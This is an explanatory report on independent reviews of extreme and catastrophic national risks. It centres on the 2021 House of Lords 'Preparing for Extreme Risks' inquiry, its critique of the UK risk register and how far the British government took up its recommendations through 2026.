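# Independent National Reviews of Extreme and Global Catastrophic Risks: What They Examined and How Governments Used Them

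## What an independent review of extreme risk is

In an independent review of extreme risk, people who do not run a state's risk work examine how well that state understands and prepares for the largest disasters, and they publish their own conclusions. These disasters include pandemics, engineered pathogens, nuclear war, failures of essential technology and harm from artificial intelligence. In Britain, reviews since 2020 by a House of Lords committee, a panel of engineers and a statutory inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic have examined how the government assesses extreme risks. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and various commissions have studied biological threats. The Netherlands and Norway also have reviews. Most of these reviews ended with a report. Standing reviews, which recur or are carried out by a permanent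 body, are much rarer.

### Extreme, global catastrophic and existential risk

Extreme risk is the broadest of the terms in use. It means a risk of very large harm to a country or the world, usually one that experts think unlikely in any one year. The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found no single accepted definition and drew up its own, which covers events that would cause "widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and frustrate the government's strategic aims. The definition includes slow dangers, such as growing resistance to antibiotics, as well as sudden shocks. A failure of Britain's whole electricity grid would qualify because water, fuel distribution and communications would soon fail too, even though most of the world would carry on as before.

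A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event, such as a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, that would seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Congress wrote nearly the same definition into US federal law in December 2022. The same statute limits existential risk to the potential for human extinction, though many scholars also include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone would meet all of these definitions. A smaller one that ruined harvests around the world would be only a global catastrophe, so the type of hazard alone does not determine which term applies.

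The statute also sets no numerical threshold. In *Global Existential Risks*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke describes how the first American assessment under that law dealt with climate change. The assessment's analysts cited a threshold for catastrophe of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people, and found no published study that predicted a single event on that scale. They did not classify climate change as an existential risk, though with a lower threshold they might still have called it a catastrophic one. Much of the disagreement over what belongs on these lists is about where to set the threshold.

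### How a government ordinarily handles such risks

Governments usually list risk scenarios, score each for likelihood and impact, and make a ministry responsible for each. The British government, for example, keeps a restricted list, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. The current edition is the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026).

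Each ministry scans its own field for dangers. For each danger, it writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of the event that planners prepare for. Panels of experts challenge the scenario, the ministry scores it, and scientific advisers and ministers approve the result. The Lords committee said that choosing a scenario somewhere between the worst possible and the most likely is a subjective judgement.

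Both scores run from 1 to 5. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a likelihood of 1 as a chance below 0.2% and a likelihood of 5 as a chance above 25%. Likelihood is assessed over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts because hostile intentions change faster. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and international order. A matrix shows all 95 public risks by their two scores. The pandemic scenario, in which half the population falls ill, has an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, which is a chance of 5 to 25% within five years. A national power outage has the same impact but a low likelihood. Officials treat the evolving impact of AI, like climate change, as a "chronic" risk and assess it by a separate method, though ministries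 must also show how it could worsen the sudden events on the main list.

In the UK, every risk has a lead government department, which must plan for it. Since the pandemic, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, has co-led planning for risks that would involve the whole system. The government has otherwise kept the arrangement, arguing that departments have the expertise and know the people in their sectors. Reviewers have found serious faults in this approach, including its neglect of risks that trigger one another.

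### Why governments turn to outsiders

One reason is that the ministry that scores a risk also writes the plan for it. According to a Cabinet Office paper that the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2024) made public, the Cabinet Office sends the ministry a spreadsheet once a scenario is agreed, and the ministry fills in the likelihood and impact. The expert panels are a real check on the scenarios, but in 2021 the Cabinet Office secretariat that coordinated the process had no power to formally audit any ministry's plan. Many organisations separate these roles under a model known as the three lines of defence.

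Officials also rarely find out whether their estimates for rare events were right. A badly calibrated weather forecaster finds out within a season. But a likelihood score of 2 for a natural hazard means a 0.2 to 1% chance in five years, or roughly one event every 500 to 2,500 years, and no official will serve long enough to learn whether the score was right. The coronavirus pandemic did test one estimate. The peer who opened a House of Lords (2023) debate recalled officials telling Parliament that other governments regarded the British assessment as a gold standard, and that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, the count was 211,000, about two thousand times that estimate. Outsiders might have asked how anyone arrived at 100, although they would not necessarily have had a better figure.

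The timing of costs also discourages prevention. The Lords committee concluded that prevention is much cheaper than response, but that governments have a standing disincentive to pay for it, especially when the event is improbable. A minister who buys a stockpile pays for it this year, while any benefit comes under a successor. Researchers at the University of Cambridge likewise blame political systems that give policy-makers too little reason to think about long-term problems, and say that civil services often lack technical expertise and imagination. Outside reviewers are free of these political pressures because they have no budget to defend or election to win, but that freedom also makes it easy for them to recommend measures that others must pay for.

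### Kinds of review

Six kinds of body do or could do this work. A parliamentary committee consists of legislators. A statutory inquiry has a chair, usually a judge, who uses legal powers to investigate a matter of public concern. A learned academy is a self-governing society of scientists or engineers. A contracted research centre does analysis for a ministry. The RAND Corporation, for example, operates one for the US Department of Homeland Security. A commission is a panel of prominent outsiders, though in Britain a single reviewer often does the same job. An auditor is a permanent office that checks the government's spending and performance for the legislature.

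| Kind of review | Who appoints it | Access to secret material | Power to compel evidence | Government's duty to reply | Does it survive its report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary committee | The legislature | What ministers agree to show | Formal powers, seldom used in Britain | By convention | Only if it is a permanent committee |
| Statutory inquiry | A minister | Can demand it, with limits on publication | Yes | None in the British act | Normally not |
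| Learned academy | The academy, often at a ministry's request | What the ministry grants | None | None | The academy does, its panel does not |
| Contracted research centre | A ministry, by contract | Staff with clearance may see it | None | None, unless a statute adds one | Yes, while the contract lasts |
| Commission | A minister, a legislature or a private sponsor | What the sponsor can arrange | Usually none | Only if its terms require one | Seldom |
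| Auditor | Head of state and legislature together | Wide legal access to government records | Yes, over those records | By law or convention | Yes |

Access to confidential government information can limit how much of its reasoning a review can publish. Ministers let the Lords committee read the less secret of the two versions of the NSRA, and its members used it to test their conclusions. They could not discuss its contents in their report, so readers could not check that part of the reasoning.

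The power to compel evidence matters most where officials would rather not cooperate. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes British inquiries that started without this power, found they needed it and lost time converting to a form that had it. Inquiries have also become slow and expensive. Their average cost rose from £8.2 million in the decade to 2014 to £69.4 million in the decade after, although McKee and colleagues attribute this to scope and purpose as much as to legal form. The Bichard Inquiry of 2004, one of the most effective British inquiries, had no legal powers, took eight months and led to criminal record checks. Ministers can use the Inquiries Act 2005 only where particular events have caused public concern, could cause it, or may have occurred. An inquiry can therefore study pandemic preparations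 after a pandemic, but is poorly suited to examining an extreme risk that has not yet led to a catastrophe.

The law sets few requirements for how the government replies to an inquiry. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government told a committee of the UK Parliament in March 2024 that the 2005 act has no provisions for carrying out an inquiry's recommendations, and that monitoring is ad hoc. Even a prompt reply may come after the reviewing body has dissolved. The House of Lords committee ceased to exist on the day it published its report, 3 December 2021, and the UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) followed in March. Brian Langstaff, who chaired the inquiry into infected blood, kept it open after the final report to watch what the government did, but only because his terms of reference happened to cover the government's response. The Dutch Safety Board,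 which investigated the Netherlands' handling of COVID-19, is a permanent body that also has legal powers.

### The four steps of uptake, and the problem of credit

Uptake is how far a recommendation progresses through four stages after publication. First, the government accepts it. Next, someone is given the responsibility and money to carry it out. Then they do the work. Finally, the measure remains in force years later, after the ministers who agreed to it have left.

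Two British reviews of social policy show how differently reviews can turn out. In 2011 the economist Andrew Dilnot proposed a lifetime cap on what people pay for their own social care. Parliament passed the cap into law, but Dilnot had not proposed a way to fund it, and successive governments delayed and then shelved it. The Pensions Commission of the mid-2000s proposed that employers automatically enrol workers in a pension. The scheme survived a change of government in 2010 and is still running. The third step is harder to observe for extreme risks, because a ministry can finish a plan but only an exercise or a disaster will show whether it works.

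Few counts separate these steps. McKee and colleagues cite one by the Thirlwall Inquiry, a statutory inquiry into deaths at an English hospital. It reviewed 29 earlier inquiries and found that governments and others had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, only about a fifth. The count covers adoption, so it does not show how many of the 302 lasted.

It is also hard to tell whether a review caused a policy change, because a government may do what the review recommended for its own reasons. Jill Rutter, a former civil servant, observes in PoliticsHome's *The Do's and Don'ts of conducting a policy review* (2025) that ministers sometimes commission a review to prepare the ground for changes they already plan to make, and choose a well-known figure to add credibility. In 2002 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, used a review of the health service by the banker Derek Wanless as the basis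 for a tax rise he already intended. He passed over another candidate, Adair Turner, who wanted to ask more fundamental questions. Judging the Wanless review by its uptake alone would therefore overstate its influence.

A review's influence is especially hard to establish in extreme risk because a policy can have many possible causes. The UK government presents its resilience action plan as the product of its own review, which it carried out in response to the COVID-19 and Grenfell Tower fire inquiries. If the plan includes a measure that the Lords committee requested in 2021, the cause might be that request, either inquiry, the pandemic itself, or officials who already wanted the measure. The case for a review's influence is strongest when no ministry had been planning the measure, the measure follows the reviewers' own design, and ministers credit them for it. Even then, the influence isn't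 proven, because ministers have reasons to give too much credit to a respected outsider who agrees with them.

### What became of past policy reviews

The British government keeps no systematic record of the reviews it commissions, so Paxton and Rutter (2025) compiled a partial list for *Reviewing reviews*, another study for the Institute for Government. They searched the parliamentary record for House of Commons debates with "review", "commission", "independent" or "reform" in the title, and checked by hand which ones concerned a review that a central ministry had commissioned from an outsider. They left out public inquiries and found 66 reviews commissioned between May 2010 and July 2024, of which 38 took less than a year. They also interviewed people who had led or commissioned reviews, and drew on an earlier case study of the Pensions Commission.

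Paxton and Rutter acknowledge that their sample is a snapshot. It misses some prominent reviews because of how the debates about them were titled, and it presumably favours reviews that members of parliament found worth debating. They did not calculate what share of recommendations governments carried out. They based their explanations of success and failure on the interviews and well-known cases, so these are informed judgements rather than statistical results.

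Some reviews fail because they lose their sponsor. Michael Gove commissioned a national food strategy from the businessman Henry Dimbleby in 2018, but by the time Dimbleby finished in 2021, a different minister held the post and largely rejected the strategy. Reviews can also fail because their recommendations need substantial new money, which requires the Treasury's support. Others never had political backing. When Howard Davies told the prime minister that his commission favoured a third runway at Heathrow, the reaction was, in Davies's words, as though "a case of Salmonella had broken out at the kitchens in Eton". Construction of the runway had not begun ten years later.

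The Pensions Commission did nearly everything differently. Its three members published their evidence before their proposals, so that people could agree on the problem first. They spread the burden between employers, who would have to contribute, and workers, who would face a higher state pension age. They also talked to the opposition, which helped the scheme outlast the government that had commissioned it. A review can evidently succeed even if the motives for setting it up were bad, since Brown had agreed to the commission only on a timetable that put its final report after the 2005 election, when he might have been in a position to shelve it.

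Reviewers disagree about how closely to work with the government. Some negotiate their recommendations with the ministry while writing, so that it can accept them at once, while others think this compromises the independence that made the review worth having. The problem is harder for extreme risks because the reviewers may be the only people who press for their recommendations. Pensioners and airlines complain when a government drops a proposal that would have helped them, but hardly anyone lobbies for protection against a disaster that has never occurred. Ed Balls, a former minister who was involved in many reviews, advises reviewers to ask for the chance and the resources to write a follow-up report a year after publication. Dilnot estimates that he still spends half a day to a day each week arguing for the reform he proposed in 2011.

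## The House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, 2020–2021

The House of Lords' Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee existed from 15 October 2020 until it published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021. It was a special committee, appointed to study one subject and then disband, and the Lords' Liaison Committee had recommended it during the pandemic. Its remit was "to consider risk assessment and risk planning in the context of disruptive national hazards". The committee asked whether the government had a reliable system for managing risks, whether that system could cope with events that were unpredicted or that struck many parts of society at once, and how people outside government should take part. It never intended to investigate the handling of COVID-19.

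James Arbuthnot chaired the committee of twelve peers, several of whom had worked on extreme risks before. According to the declarations of interest in the House of Lords report, the astronomer Martin Rees was involved in research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Des Browne and David Triesman were visiting researchers. Browne was also vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Robert Mair was an emeritus professor of civil engineering, and Arbuthnot advised a council on protecting electricity grids from solar storms. In a later debate, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, the minister answering for the government, Neville-Rolfe (2023), called Rees the report's father, or perhaps its grandfather. Members with these ties brought expertise, but some members probably already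 believed that governments neglect such risks when they joined the committee.

The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between November 2020 and June 2021. It first heard from Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated the NSRA, and from two former government chief scientific advisers. It then heard from specialists in particular hazards, insurers, businesses, local emergency planners and officials from Sweden, Singapore and the Netherlands. The last witnesses were the responsible minister and Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser.

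Members did not see the less secret version of the NSRA, classified as Official-Sensitive, until June 2021. The last hearing was that month, so they could make little use of it in questioning witnesses. They also spoke privately with two successive ministers about possible changes to the document.

### What the committee found wrong

The committee concluded that the government's method was biased against unlikely but very severe risks. One reason was that, for the 2019 NSRA, officials judged each of about 130 risks by its chance of occurring within two years. Hargreaves defended the short period because forecasts become more uncertain further ahead, but Vallance told members, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee wanted officials to add a fifteen-year period for the least likely and most significant risks. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 2%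 chance of occurring within two years and about a 14% chance within fifteen. A longer period raises the figures for other hazards too, so it would not by itself raise the ranking of a hazard whose annual chance stays the same. It matters more for dangers that are growing, such as resistance to antibiotics, or that can change quickly, such as new technologies.

The committee also distrusted the matrix on which officials plotted likelihood against impact. Each step on the two five-point scales represented a tenfold increase. The committee found that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is at least one full step, especially for malicious acts for which there were no statistics. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, objected that officials averaged the impact scores for different kinds of harm. An event that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for environmental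 damage would average 3, which on a tenfold scale represents a hundredth of the impact of a 5.

The committee thought Treasury rules made matters worse. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising projects, discounts future benefits, or counts them for less than immediate ones. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, said this method does not suit spending that works like insurance. The committee cited research that found the benefits of reducing disaster risk are, on average, about four times the costs. That supports spending more on prevention in general, but an average over many projects is weak evidence about a measure against one rare catastrophe, whose probability nobody knows well.

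Officials also assessed most risks one at a time, although one failure often causes others. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate and environmental risks, described tests of the electricity system in which 40% of the failures spread to other infrastructure. In separate work on flooding, 15% of homes were at risk, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. Hall's figures are some of the best evidence in the report because they come from analysis of actual networks, while many of the other criticisms rest on opinion. But they do not show how long such failures would last. Ian Lisk, who chaired a group of public bodies that checks parts of the NSRA, warned that no country had worked out how to assess linked risks.

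The committee called the secrecy around the NSRA unwarranted. Nine expert groups scrutinised risks that cut across departments, but details of the groups and their members were hard to obtain. Some of the public bodies in Lisk's group lacked the security clearance to review everything they were supposed to. Local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies in England, struggled to get information and had to copy what they received into their own templates by hand.

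Members accepted that the government had to protect some information about malicious attacks, but secrecy cannot explain every gap in communication. The president of Logistics UK, which represents freight companies, told the committee that he was unaware of the government's risk register, although anyone could download the public version.

Most witnesses thought it sensible in principle to put one department in charge of each risk, but in practice the others often failed to plan for them. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, gave the example of the Department for Education, which had no plan of its own for a pandemic, a risk assigned to the health department. When the Ministry of Defence ran an exercise on the combined effects of COVID-19 and Brexit, its officials noticed that departments might be planning in isolation, without understanding how they would need one another's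 support.

Nobody had the authority to correct this. Hargreaves described the secretariat's approach to departments as "one of support rather than audit". The ministerial subcommittee that coordinated work on threats and hazards had stopped operating in July 2019, six months before the first confirmed British cases of COVID-19.

The committee also criticised Parliament, calling it "too passive" in examining the government's plans. Pickles told members that Parliament had played no part in checking whether the country was ready for many of the risks, and that its last report on pandemic risk was more than a decade old. She added that House of Commons select committees each follow one department, so they are unlikely to notice issues that no single department covers. The committee relied heavily on her testimony for this finding and did not count past inquiries or debates.

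### Two misjudged risks

The planning figure of up to 100 deaths, which COVID-19 greatly exceeded, comes from the 2017 edition of the National Risk Register. Officials gave pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases separate entries and rated both 4 out of 5 for likelihood over five years. They estimated that pandemic influenza could infect up to half the population with symptoms and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For an emerging disease, such as one caused by a novel coronavirus, they expected several thousand people to have symptoms and no more than 100 to die.

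Officials had rated a new infectious disease as fairly likely, so this example does not fit the charge of bias against unlikely events. They instead underestimated how large an outbreak could be. Hargreaves recalled an "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, said that senior policymakers had been incredulous at the idea that an outbreak could still kill millions.

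Yet officials had rehearsed for both coronavirus and influenza outbreaks in 2016. In Exercise Alice, they imagined a large British outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and identified problems with quarantine, self-isolation and protective equipment. In Exercise Cygnus, they simulated an influenza pandemic and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part in Cygnus, said that the EU referendum and Brexit took priority and left little will to act on the results. A more realistic estimate of coronavirus deaths might therefore have changed little, since the government had not prepared adequately even for the much larger number of deaths it expected from influenza.

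The other example is the eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, in April and May 2010. Volcanic ash can damage aircraft engines, so authorities in 12 European countries closed 300 airports for a week in April. The closures affected seven million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 edition of the National Risk Register mentioned volcanoes. Beddington, who was chief scientific adviser at the time, told the committee that nobody had thought about the risk from Iceland's volcanoes, even though they erupt frequently. The committee thought that lack of preparation and excessive caution had led authorities to close more airspace than necessary.

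The committee discussed the eruption under the heading of "black swans", a term it used both for events that are nearly impossible to foresee and for known dangers that a country leaves unaddressed. Officials could have found the hazard of an Icelandic eruption in the historical record, but they tended to overlook risks that Britain had not experienced directly. By 2020 the register included volcanoes, though it still concentrated on Icelandic ones. The eruption was a costly disruption rather than a catastrophe, so it is better evidence that officials left hazards off the register than that they underrated the worst ones.

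### Which hazards the committee studied closely

The committee's six case studies covered climate change, space weather, biological security, COVID-19, the Icelandic eruption and a damaged reservoir. COVID-19 received the longest treatment. The report covers biological attacks and accidents more briefly, through two main cases. In 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five. In 1971, fishermen on the Aral Sea caught smallpox after a leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory.

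Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, told members that there was no oversight of dual-use research, which has beneficial purposes but could also help someone cause harm. Advances in synthetic biology were making it easier to recreate known viruses and to make bacteria more dangerous.

Britain already had a Biological Security Strategy, published in 2018. One of its 48 pages covered how to carry it out. A board of officials was supposed to report on progress to the ministerial subcommittee that closed in 2019. Opi Outhwaite, a law professor, said the government had implemented very little of the strategy by the time COVID-19 appeared. The committee asked for a renewed strategy with a published implementation plan and a debate in both houses. It also wanted a global system for detecting new diseases and international agreements to reduce the danger from laboratories that handle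 the deadliest pathogens. It made no specific recommendation on how Britain should regulate dual-use research.

The committee covered space weather in more technical detail. A severe solar storm could damage transformers across the national grid, and repairs would take weeks or months. It could also disable satellite navigation, on which the emergency services' communications depend. Forecasters would probably have about 12 hours' notice, but would learn the storm's polarity, which determines how badly it affects the Earth, only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. The largest storm on record struck in 1859, before countries had electricity grids. The committee concluded that resilience was the best defence. It made no separate recommendation on solar storms, but referred to its general proposals for informing the public.

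The inquiry's most practical recommendations concerned infrastructure. Although the Toddbrook Reservoir, above the town of Whaley Bridge, had complied fully with the law, heavy rain partly destroyed its spillway in August 2019, and the authorities evacuated 1,500 people. David Balmforth, who led the independent review, told the committee that the spillway should have withstood a one-in-10,000-year flood but failed in slightly less than a one-in-100-year flood.

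Fortunately, local planners had voluntarily used surplus funds to pay for a map showing where the water would flow and whom to evacuate. The committee recommended making such plans compulsory. It also wanted a register of ageing infrastructure and a law requiring operators of essential infrastructure to publish audited plans for keeping services running.

AI received little attention. The committee questioned four witnesses in a session that dealt with AI, including Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but reported little more than that they favoured international efforts to reduce its risks. None of the report's 59 numbered conclusions and recommendations mentions AI. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science that invited three committee members to brief journalists, listed pandemics, biological threats, climate change and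 space weather as examples of the risks examined, but not AI. This may be partly because the report appeared a year before ChatGPT was released. The committee gave nuclear war even less space, mentioning it only as a traditional threat that had not gone away.

### The main recommendations

The committee wanted a permanent body to examine the government's preparations and a greater role for Parliament in checking them.

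| Recommendation | What the committee specified |
|---|---|
| Office for Preparedness and Resilience | A non-departmental body under a new Government Chief Risk Officer, with a standing council of expert advisers. It would analyse the country's preparedness, set standards and keep a digital library of lessons from emergencies and exercises. |
| Published audits | The Office would audit departments against its standards and estimate the cost of failures to invest. Ministers would sign off annual reports and lay them before Parliament for debate. |
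| Yearly debate | Both houses would debate the NSRA every year. |
| Joint select committee | A Joint Resilience and Contingencies Select Committee would examine risk planning, with access to all relevant information, including the NSRA. |
| Spending target | The government would set a "flexible and evidence-based" target for spending on resilience, based on the capabilities and measures that the Office identified. |
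| Regular exercises | Every risk plan would state how often to test it. Ministers and the most senior officials would take part, and the government would publish the lessons. Follow-up checks would take place after one, two and five years. |

The committee also asked the government to restore the ministerial subcommittee and to publish the Official-Sensitive NSRA, except where this would directly endanger national security. It proposed several changes to the NSRA's method and a booklet, issued every two years, on preparing for emergencies, modelled on one that Sweden sends to its citizens. The government replied that it agreed with the spirit of the report.

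Some witnesses had suggested a minister for resilience instead of an independent office. Letwin argued that such a minister would never be senior enough to persuade the prime minister and the chancellor to pay for something that was not yet happening, and the committee agreed. But an independent office would have the same problem, because it would have no money to give ministries and no power to force them to act, so it would depend on publicity and Parliament. The spending target might have helped, but the committee did not propose a figure.

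The design also compromised the Office's independence. Ministers would sign off the annual reports, which would give the people under examination some control over the results. The Office would also set preparedness standards and then audit departments against them, two roles that the three lines of defence model keeps separate. If a standard was too low, the auditors would have to criticise their own organisation.

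### General resilience or specific prevention

The committee's central claim was that "generalised resilience is the right response" to increasingly unpredictable risks. It wanted the government to rely less on forecasting individual disasters and to build a broad ability to withstand and recover from shocks, whatever their cause.

One argument for this is that different disasters often have similar effects. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who studied risk communication at Cambridge, recommended that planners start from those effects and work backwards. A solar storm, a cyberattack or a flooded substation could each leave a town without power, water or telephones, and backup generators would help in all three cases. Planners also guess wrong, as they did about the Icelandic volcano and the coronavirus. Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor at Warwick, warned that preparing too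 narrowly for particular dangers can leave a system less able to cope with others, though he still thought listing particular dangers was useful.

General resilience does much less to prevent disasters, because the causes differ even where the effects are alike. Stricter laboratory controls make a pathogen less likely to escape, but they do not protect against a solar storm. Mark Walport, another former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the government already used its risk assessment mainly to manage emergencies and clear up afterwards, and too little for prevention. Organising the NSRA around common consequences, as the committee proposed, could make that imbalance worse.

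Resilience also depends on having enough people and institutions left to respond. Trained volunteers and household supplies would be valuable in a two-week power cut, but would help far less in a pandemic that disabled hospitals, emergency services and the workers who keep the power on. For catastrophes of that size, reducing their likelihood may be the only measure that makes much difference.

The case for specific prevention over a general programme depends on how confidently experts can identify the worst dangers in advance, and on whether anyone knows how to make them less likely. Suppose a country faces ten hazards, and the expected loss from each is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Nine have an expected loss of 1 unit each, and the tenth, an engineered pandemic, has an expected loss of 91. A general programme that reduced every loss by a tenth would save 10 units,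 while halving the probability of the pandemic would save about 45. But if officials chose one of the other nine hazards and halved its probability, they would save only half a unit.

The committee's evidence supports both approaches. The Toddbrook evacuation benefited from a plan for that reservoir, and the committee thought such plans should be compulsory. COVID-19 supports an approach between the two. A plan for influenza alone was too narrow, but a general ability to recover from shocks would not have supplied the laboratories for mass testing, which Nelson said the government should have known it would need. Preparing for infectious diseases as a group would have covered both influenza and the coronavirus without anyone having to predict which would come first.

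The detailed recommendations were more moderate than the central claim. The committee wanted planning for common consequences, but also a shorter list of risks severe or unusual enough to need their own plans. It did not say which risks belonged on that list. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Rees (2023) focused his speech on particular dangers and said that people were still in denial about "newly emergent mega-threats".

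The two approaches can also support each other. Paul Wyatt of the Ministry of Defence told the committee that planners can often adapt a plan for one emergency to another, so work on specific risks can add to general resilience. But general resilience is a poor substitute for prevention. Vaccination and quarantine can limit an outbreak like the one on the Aral Sea, but only tighter control or closure of the weapons laboratory could have prevented the leak.

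## What the British government did with the Lords recommendations

The government replied on 17 March 2022, about fifteen weeks after the Lords committee had reported and disbanded. Ministers answered 30 recommendations one by one and labelled most of their answers. By those labels, they accepted nine, agreed with eighteen in principle, deferred one and refused two. Yet by the end of 2026 the government had not carried out several of the most ambitious proposals, and a second Lords committee was asking for some of them again.

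### The reply of March 2022

The government refused to introduce the proposed law requiring operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power and water networks, to publish audited continuity plans. Ministers said that departments already worked closely with operators and encouraged them to write such plans, and that publishing the plans could create a security risk. They promised to keep the matter under review. The other refusal covered only one part of a long recommendation on organising volunteers, the committee's suggestion to pay people for days of work they missed while helping in an emergency.

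The deferred recommendation was a minor one, to rename the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Ministers wanted to wait for the Crisis Capabilities Review, an internal study led by Matthew Rycroft, the most senior official at the Home Office. The old name was still in use in July 2026, when the witness list in the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) described Roger Hargreaves as the secretariat's director.

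The labels overstate how much the government agreed to. Ministers "accepted" a recommendation to consider a residential course on national security for rising leaders, which committed them only to considering it and publishing a statement by June 2022. Agreement "in principle" could mean even less. Ministers agreed in principle that evacuation plans for reservoirs should be compulsory, then promised to consider the idea alongside another review. They also agreed in principle with a package of changes to the NSRA, but offered to assess some risks over five years, while the committee had asked for fifteen years for the least likely and most significant risks.

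The government also agreed "in principle" to the largest proposal, an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. Ministers supported the aim of stronger accountability and better checks on departments' plans, but put off a decision on the office and the post until after the Crisis Capabilities Review and the COVID-19 Inquiry. They warned that a new body might weaken the accountability of those already managing the risks. The committee's central recommendation was therefore deferred for more than two years while the government awaited the inquiry's first report, published in 2024.

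Ministers also wrote that they had already identified many of the improvements through their own exercises and other reports, including one by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Some of the dates support this claim. The National Situation Centre, which gathers data for managing crises, opened in September 2021, three months before the committee reported. The government had also promised a new biological security strategy in its Integrated Review of foreign and security policy, published in March 2021. Its acceptance of those recommendations is therefore weak evidence of the committee's influence.

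In 13 of its 30 answers, the government mentioned a forthcoming resilience strategy, which was to cover spending, local forums, insurance and communication with the public, among other subjects. Nobody could judge those answers until the government published the strategy.

### The Resilience Framework and the debate of January 2023

In December 2022 the government published the UK Government Resilience Framework. Its three principles were a shared understanding of risks, prevention rather than cure wherever possible, and involving the whole of society. The government also created a head of resilience and a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office, and promised Parliament an annual statement.

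The House of Lords debated the committee's report the following month, thirteen months after publication. According to the record on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, James Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, called the government's reply positive, said that neither refusal concerned a central theme, and described the framework as "a good start". Des Browne, another committee member, thought the report had already improved the country's resilience. He said that Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, had acknowledged in a letter to all peers that the framework built on the committee's work.

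That acknowledgement is some of the better evidence that the committee influenced policy, although it was relayed by a committee member and came from a minister seeking peers' support for a new document. Arbuthnot himself said that officials had been working on the framework during the inquiry. The committee may have shaped the framework's themes, but the government had already decided to write it.

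Arbuthnot's main complaints were that the framework was "shy" about independent challenge, without which he argued the risk of complacency remained, and that it promised the Treasury would "continue" to make investment decisions offering the best value for money, which he found ominous. He did not object to value for money itself, but the committee had concluded that the Treasury's existing approach discouraged spending on unlikely disasters, and members wanted that approach to change. Another committee member added that resilience implies redundancy, and that the Treasury would have to accept paying for some things the country would never use.

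Browne was worried that the government's new structures would not last. Ministers had closed the old subcommittee on threats and hazards in 2019, and the defence secretary had explained the closure as part of a "wider consolidation" of committees. Browne asked how the government would protect the new structures from another consolidation, and whether it had considered a statutory body like the Climate Change Committee, which advises on climate policy and reports to Parliament on progress. He also pointed out that the framework was only a first step towards the national resilience strategy that the Integrated Review had called for nearly two years earlier.

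### Six recommendations, followed to 2026

A Labour government published the next major document, the Resilience Action Plan, in July 2025. The minister who introduced it in the Commons presented resilience as a form of insurance (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The plan aims to continuously assess how resilient the country is, help the whole of society prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office reported on the plan's first year in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

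The table shows the progress of six proposals through the four steps of uptake. The academy was the government's own idea, which ministers proposed in response to a recommendation on skills.

| Proposal | Accepted in March 2022? | Responsibility and money | Carried out by late 2026? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial subcommittee | Yes | A cabinet minister to chair it | Yes, before the reply | Doubtful |
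| Government Chief Risk Officer | Deferred | A head of resilience instead | No | – |
| Spending target | In principle | None | No | – |
| Statutory footing for local resilience forums | In principle | Grants for the forums, but no legislation | No | – |
| Resilience academy | Yes, as part of a wider answer on skills | Part of the government's training programme | Yes | So far |
| Scrutiny by Parliament | Yearly debate accepted, joint committee "welcomed" | The joint committee left to Parliament | In part | Too early to tell |

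The ministerial subcommittee shows why the fourth step matters. By the time it replied, the government had set up a subcommittee of the National Security Council, the forum where senior ministers discuss security. The subcommittee was called National Security Ministers, and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a cabinet minister based in the Cabinet Office, was to chair its discussions of resilience. On paper, this fully met the recommendation within four months. But by 2026 another group of peers was recommending a National Security Council subcommittee on resilience, according to *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), a commentary on the second Lords report for the consultancy SAMI. Some group of ministers may still have been doing this work, since governments often merge and rename such committees. If so, it had not convinced the peers that it could coordinate departments.

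In 2022 ministers wrote that they had established the UK Resilience Forum in 2021 to bring together government, business and voluntary groups, and they relied on it in answering several recommendations. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the UK Resilience Forum would hold its "inaugural meeting" that autumn.

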